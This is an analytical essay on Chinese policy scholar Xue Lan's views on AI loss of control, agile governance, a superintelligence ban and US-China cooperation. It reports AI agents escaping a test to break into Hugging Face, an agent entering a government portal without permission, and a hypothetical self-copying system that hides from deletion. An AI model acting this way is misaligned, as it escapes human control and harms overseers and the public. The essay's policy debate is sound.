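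Xue was earlier in calling for global bottom lines based on a shared fear of losing control, and in raising the question of human survival. The Party's Third Plenum, a meeting that sets national strategy, called for oversight of AI safety in July 2024, four months after his interview. Official study materials, co-edited by Xi, urged forward-looking prevention and grouped AI safety with biological security and natural disasters. Ng considers this one of the strongest public signs of concern among China's leaders. Sheehan (2024), in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing*, also saw AI safety becoming a higher priority for Beijing, though he thought it was still tied to geopolitical competition.

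The internet regulator first explicitly described a loss-of-control scenario in a September 2024 document, five months after Xue's keynote. A September 2025 version added a principle of "preventing loss of control". The Straits Times reported that an expert commentary on the regulator's website later explained this as guarding against threats to human survival and development.

Xue may have helped bring about this change. He was advising the government throughout, and on the second day of the Beijing meeting the scientists presented their red lines to senior Chinese officials. IDAIS reports that the officials "expressed enthusiasm", though it organised the meeting and had reason to describe it as a success. None of this shows that his advice changed an official text, but it weakens the case that his views simply followed official language.

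Xue was clearly following Xi in July 2026, because Xi had already named loss of control when Xue spoke to *People's Daily*. A week after Xi's speech, the website of *Qiushi*, the Party's main theoretical journal, published Zhong Yan's *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* (2026), a commentary on the Hugging Face break-in. Zhong wrote that more and more people saw loss of control as a real risk rather than science fiction.

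In September, after the heads of three American AI companies had called for slower development, the Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun replied that "fear-mongering" would only hamper AI governance, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026). The wording in Xinhua's original Chinese report is closer to "spreading all kinds of threat narratives". The question put to Guo also mentioned Dario Amodei's claim that a Chinese lead in AI would endanger American security. Guo may therefore have been objecting mainly to the portrayal of China as a threat, so his reply is poor evidence that Beijing had stopped worrying about loss of control.

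State Security Minister Chen Yixin published an essay on AI the day before Guo spoke. According to The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026), Chen's main concern was social stability, followed by cyberthreats, and he did not mention extinction. Xue named loss of control again in his October essay, after both men's statements.

On 27 November, *Qiushi*'s website published *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026), a commentary on the challenges of governing AI. It warns that advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraint, and that AI could develop goals people did not intend and even threaten human survival. A web commentary has much less authority than a speech by Xi, but this one is more explicit about survival than Xue's July interview or October essay. Xue had raised the same danger as a question in April 2024.

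## Where he differs from Western researchers who warn of extinction

The best place to compare Xue with such researchers is Senator Sanders's panel on Capitol Hill, where he appeared with two of them on the evening of 29 April 2026 (the morning of 30 April in Beijing). Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist who founded the Future of Life Institute, and David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, sat with Sanders. Xue and Zeng Yi joined by video.

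### What Sanders asked Xue

Sanders began by asking the panellists whether Geoffrey Hinton was exaggerating when he gave a 10 to 20 percent chance that AI wipes out humanity. In Pekingnology's transcript, Tegmark, Zeng and Krueger all took the danger seriously. Sanders then asked Xue whether countries had come together to deal with AI. He later asked Xue how China regulates AI and whether it worries about children's screen time, but did not return to the question of extinction with him.

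Xue did ask to speak once, to talk about rivalry between the United States and China, but he had probably prepared for a question about it that Sanders skipped. In I-AIIG's text of his answers, Sanders asks about the rivalry directly and quotes an earlier lecture in which Xue called it "the big elephant in the room". That question isn't in the transcript. Xue's choice of topic therefore may not mean that he cared more about rivalry than extinction. If the organisers divided up the questions in advance, his silence on extinction is weak evidence of what he thinks.

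I-AIIG's summary wrongly credits Xue with what the others said. Its line that uncontrollable AI is not science fiction echoes a question Sanders put to Krueger and Zeng. The summary also attributes to all four speakers a warning that current assessments may underestimate the risks, which was Tegmark's and Krueger's point. Xue heads the institute, so he presumably didn't object to the summary, but he made neither claim that evening.

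However, all four wanted Chinese and American scientists to work together on safety, and none thought governments were doing enough. Xue has also signed joint warnings with Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and the *International Dialogues on AI Safety* page lists him with Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who has long worked on keeping AI under control.

The differences are not simply between Chinese and Western views. Zeng largely shared the two Western researchers' alarm, though he was more hopeful than Krueger that a future superintelligence could be "super altruistic". Zeng is an AI scientist and Xue is a policy scholar, which may explain how they talk better than their nationality does.

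### How likely is a catastrophe?

Tegmark and Krueger both thought Hinton's figure was too low. Tegmark put the risk of ending civilisation as we know it at "a lot higher than 20%" if companies press ahead with completely unregulated AI. Krueger put it above 50% if nobody does anything. According to Mattila's *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab?*, Krueger considers human extinction "more likely than not" unless governments change course.

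Xue gave no number. He mentioned "the great uncertainty involved in AI risks" as one reason why international efforts had not worked well.

Xue has good grounds for not putting a number on the risk. An airline's accident rate comes from millions of flights, whereas estimates of AI risk are personal judgements that change a lot. Krueger told the panel that Hinton's own view is closer to 50 percent, but that Hinton lowers it out of respect for other experts. Governments are unlikely to agree on such a figure, but they might agree on how to test a model or whom to call in an emergency.

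However, the figures can be badly wrong and still support strong action, as Nicolas Miailhe, co-founder of AI Safety Connect, argued in 澎湃新闻's *米埃勒：AI若有20%的概率毁灭人类，我们该怎么办？* (2026). He said that industries such as aviation, medicine and nuclear technology accept only risks far below 1 percent, sometimes as low as 0.001 percent. If the true risk from AI were a hundredth of Hinton's lower figure, it would be 0.1 percent, still a hundred times that strictest limit. The comparison is rough, because those industries measure risk per flight or per year, but the gap is very large.

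Miailhe has the better argument, because uncertainty is a reason for more caution when the harm would be irreversible. Xue seems to accept this, since on 第一财经 in August 2026 he treated AI's unknowns as part of what makes it dangerous. He could accept Tegmark's and Krueger's estimates without contradicting himself, because both apply to a world that fails to regulate AI, and he wants to regulate it.

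The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) makes loss of control more believable, but it gives much less evidence about extinction, because Hugging Face eventually fought the agents off. CCTV News reported that the UN's scientific panel on AI examined the incident in its first thematic brief, whose title mentioned the risk of losing human control. Bengio, who co-chairs the panel, told the Security Council that this risk was moving from theory to reality.

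It would be more informative to know whether such behaviour becomes rarer as models improve, and whether a model could resist a determined effort to shut it down. Krueger's estimate would look much more reasonable if misbehaviour increased as models became more capable, despite years of work to prevent it. If developers learned to detect and remove it reliably, that would support the view, which the Singaporean broadcaster CNA attributes to most Chinese policymakers, that AI is powerful but governable.

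### Agile governance and irreversible harm

Agile governance is Xue's answer to the pacing problem, in which technology changes faster than the rules that govern it. He explained it to Kuo in June 2026 in *Agile Governance*, an episode of the Sinica Podcast. He thinks AI is a uniquely hard case because new frontier models can appear within weeks and affect almost every part of life. Regulators normally study all the evidence, try to leave no gaps, consult experts and companies, and follow due process, and by the time they finish, AI has changed.

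Xue therefore recommends three changes, which he also described to Sanders:

1. Regulators should act quickly, accept that their rules will have holes, and update them later.
2. Governments and companies should stop playing "cat and mouse" and look for risks together.
3. Regulators should avoid heavy punishment where a nudge may work, except when there is clear danger to the public.

He said China had learned by doing. It began with general principles, then passed laws on personal information, data security and cybersecurity. When large language models arrived, it added temporary rules for generative AI.

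This works well if people can recover from the first mistake. Suppose a regulator requires labels on AI-generated videos, and users learn to crop the labels out. Some viewers will be fooled, but the regulator can then write a better rule. But suppose a laboratory trains a system that copies itself onto thousands of computers abroad and hides from anyone trying to delete it. A better rule might stop another laboratory from doing the same, but it wouldn't remove the copies.

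The exception for clear danger doesn't solve this. Xue told Sanders that people may not be able to foresee all of AI's risks, so a danger may become clear only after the system has escaped. By then, punishing the company won't bring the system back under control.

Working with companies also depends on their reporting problems promptly, because regulators can't update a rule within weeks if they hear about the problem months later. According to CCTV News, an OpenAI agent entered an Australian government health statistics portal without permission in June 2026. OpenAI told the Australian government on 10 September, by writing to a public email address.

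Still, the alternative to an imperfect rule is often no rule. If countries spent ten years negotiating a treaty while models improved every few months, agile governance could give people some protection they would otherwise lack in the meantime.

Krueger wants much stronger measures. Mattila reports that he has called for "enforceable, international limits on AI capabilities" and thinks the most robust way to stop the race to superintelligence would be to stop making advanced AI chips. Governments can monitor chip factories more easily than software, and they could act without first having to recognise a dangerous model. But they would have to give up a great deal before any disaster had convinced them to do so. The AI for curing diseases that Tegmark hopes for may need advanced chips too.

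Tegmark's proposal on the panel was closer to Xue's. He wanted AI companies to meet safety standards before selling their products, as sandwich shops and drug companies must. Xue could probably accept that. But this requirement would not have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, because the agents escaped from a test, before any sale.

Xue's international bottom lines fill part of the gap, because countries would agree on them before a disaster. In his October 2026 essay, he makes human control of AI the basic principle. He expects talks between China and the United States to begin with a system for notifying each other of risks from frontier models, which he calls technical and non-political. That seems optimistic, since a country that reports a model's dangerous abilities also shows its main rival how capable the model is. A government that receives a warning also cannot stop a training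 run in the other country.

Xue recognises that enforcement is weak. He writes that global governance lacks a middle layer with both legitimacy and the power to carry out decisions. He considers the new World AI Cooperation Organization an important step towards one, but does not explain how it would make a powerful country comply. He may also want to keep rules for the most advanced systems flexible. According to the host's summary in Faggella's *A Multi-Pronged Approach to Pre-AGI Coordination*, Xue stresses that AGI governance must evolve as "an adaptive network".

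He and Krueger also seem to differ over safety testing. Xue wants countries to recognise each other's test results. Krueger helped to establish Britain's AI Safety Institute, left in early 2024, and has since called many of the testing methods "silly". If the tests miss the most dangerous behaviour, recognising their results internationally would spread false reassurance.

China's latest safety framework grades AI risks and reserves agile governance and sandboxes (controlled trials) for low-risk innovation, according to 郑's September commentary. Xue's approach would be much stronger if he explicitly adopted this division, with flexible rules for harms that society can repair and fixed limits for those it cannot. A record of near misses would help show whether flexible rules could ever be enough. If regulators regularly found dangerous behaviour in laboratories and stopped it in time, Krueger's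 case for drastic limits would be weaker.

### The superintelligence statement

Xue appears to have supported at least one proposal to halt a kind of AI development, the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*. The statement, released in October 2025, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers will build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports building it. It has more than 71,000 signatures.

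The evidence that Xue signed the statement is Zeng's remark at the panel that he, Tegmark and Xue had raised it "all together". Zeng's wording was loose, but Xue was listening and did not correct it in his own answers. Signing would not have isolated Xue at Tsinghua, since Asia Business Daily's *From AI Scholars to Far-Right Figures* names two signatories from there, Andrew Yao and Zhang Yaqin.

A ban on superintelligence is compatible with agile governance. Xue asks regulators not to wait for certainty before making rules, while the signatories ask developers not to build superintelligence until scientists are confident that it is safe. Someone who accepts incomplete rules can still object to building a poorly understood machine that might escape control. The ban would also cover only one kind of AI, and people could lift it later.

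It is harder to see how the ban would work. The Future of Life Institute describes superintelligence as AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks, and a laboratory might not be sure a system fit that description until it had built it. Regulators would need an earlier limit, perhaps on computing power or on how much AI research AI may do. They would have to revise that limit as methods improved, which agile governance could be good at. But companies that want to build superintelligence would have a strong incentive to evade it.

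The first condition for lifting the ban also needs explaining. Zeng told the panel that a completely safe AI may be mathematically impossible, citing Kurt Gödel and Alan Turing. Their results show that no single method can settle every question of certain kinds, but they don't rule out proving that a particular system is safe. If scientists can't prove a system safe, they will have to decide how much confidence in its safety is enough. Xue did not address this on the panel.

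Zeng defends the prohibition more fully in China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026). He argues that training AI on human feedback will probably not work for superintelligence, and that even small differences between its goals and human values could lead to catastrophe. He would rather slow down and lay a solid foundation for safety.

He was speaking to a commentator from *People's Daily*, and the excerpts appeared in February 2026. The subject was therefore probably not off limits when Xue left the question of a pause open in the same newspaper that July. Xue may have been unsure whether a pause could work, or found it easier to oppose superintelligence, which nobody had built, than to support slowing down the models that Chinese companies were selling.

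The ban in the statement he signed is conditional and does not cover less advanced AI, so his signature does not commit him to what Sanders proposed later. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that on 3 September 2026 Sanders announced legislation to permanently ban superintelligence and renewed his call for a pause on advanced AI.

Even a conditional ban goes further than the warning in *Qiushi*. In November, the journal described AI as a possible threat to human survival but did not call for slower development (jacquesthibs, 2026, *Trump on superintelligence*).

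If inspectors could detect a forbidden training run, a conditional ban would be a practical policy, and Xue would have a strong reason to add it to his bottom lines. Otherwise, it would mostly restrain the companies and countries willing to obey it.

### The US-China race

Xue acknowledged that the rivalry between the United States and China is real, but he told the panel that people should drop the "inaccurate narrative" of an AI race between them. He argued that disruptive innovation could bring new leaders from other countries, and that the real race was a global one to build the best model that is also safe and reliable. Axios' *Sanders splits with Washington on AI arms race with China* (2026) reported his remarks.

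This is not very convincing as a description. In October, Xue himself wrote that China and the United States were the only two countries with a full range of AI technology, and that competition between major powers was intensifying. He is more persuasive if he means that calling it a race is harmful because it makes time spent on safety look like time lost. But his point about disruptive innovation implies that cooperation would be harder, because a limit agreed between Washington and Beijing would not be enough if a company in a third country could overtake everyone.

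Tegmark and Krueger accept that there is a race and want to end it. Tegmark argued that whoever builds superintelligence first will lose control of it, so neither government would gain from winning. He compared this to the Cold War, when Reagan and Gorbachev didn't need to trust each other to see that nuclear war would be suicidal.

Xue's argument for cooperation was that "if one country is not safe, all of us are not safe". This is a good reason to cooperate on preventing accidents and misuse, but it does not show that winning the AI race would be worthless. A government that expects AI to be very useful and somewhat dangerous still has a strong reason to get ahead. The best case for cooperation depends on something like Tegmark's view of the danger, which Xue has not clearly accepted.

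He proposed that the two countries find "safe zones", areas where they have common interests despite their rivalry. These would include joint work on safety standards and technology, and I-AIIG's version adds "protocols for emergencies". In *Can China and the U.S. Work Together on Preventing Human Extinction?*, Wong (2026) proposes something more specific, a joint committee to write guidelines for testing whether AI agents seek power or act against people. Sanders made a similar proposal after the panel. His office's *Sanders Statement on Upcoming U.S.-China AI Talks*, issued on 11 May, calls for leading scientists to share technical information and develop "AI redlines".

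Xue spoke most emotionally that evening about inequality. He called it "frightening" to imagine a few countries and companies having the most powerful AI and everyone else having nothing. Krueger also worried about people outside the AI companies, but his greatest fear, like Tegmark's, was that no human would be in charge.

Someone who fears concentrated power will want to spread AI widely, whereas someone who fears losing control may prefer fewer laboratories to watch. Xue's comparison with nuclear non-proliferation suggests a compromise. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, most countries agreed not to acquire nuclear weapons and were promised access to peaceful nuclear technology. Countries could similarly share AI for farming and medicine while restricting the most dangerous models. But a few countries would still hold the most powerful AI, which is the outcome Xue fears.

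American critics objected to the cooperation itself. Before the event, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent attacked Sanders for "inviting foreign nationals to tell the United States how to regulate AI", according to Responsible Statecraft. Bessent thought the real threat to AI safety was letting any other country set the global standard.

Pekingnology quotes a Washington Post editorial, headlined "Bernie Sanders's AI cooperation fantasy is dangerous", as saying that Xue and Zeng had argued for involving the United Nations in creating guardrails. This is a poor description of Xue's answers. He mentioned UN bodies among efforts that were fragmented and less effective than they should be, and in October he questioned whether UN procedures could keep up with AI.

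The Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders can’t and won’t stop AI development, and that’s good* gives a fuller version of the objection, arguing that other countries would not match an American slowdown and that powerful countries tend to shape international rules. This is a serious argument against slowing down alone, but Xue instead asked the panel for joint work on safety, which the United States could do while staying ahead. Leadership also does not protect a country from its own mistakes. In July, an American company's agents broke into an American platform, and American control of global standards would not have stopped them.

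The critics have a stronger case about trust. Xue did not tell the panel how the United States and China could check that each other's laboratories were following a shared rule. Joint testing would help only with models that the laboratories were willing to reveal.

In November, President Trump met Xi in Shenzhen and said they had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI. According to jacquesthibs, Bessent said the two leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions. These statements support Xue's belief that rivals can find areas for cooperation, though China's record of the meeting adds little detail. The support would be much stronger if either country let the other inspect its models or delayed a model because of a shared limit.
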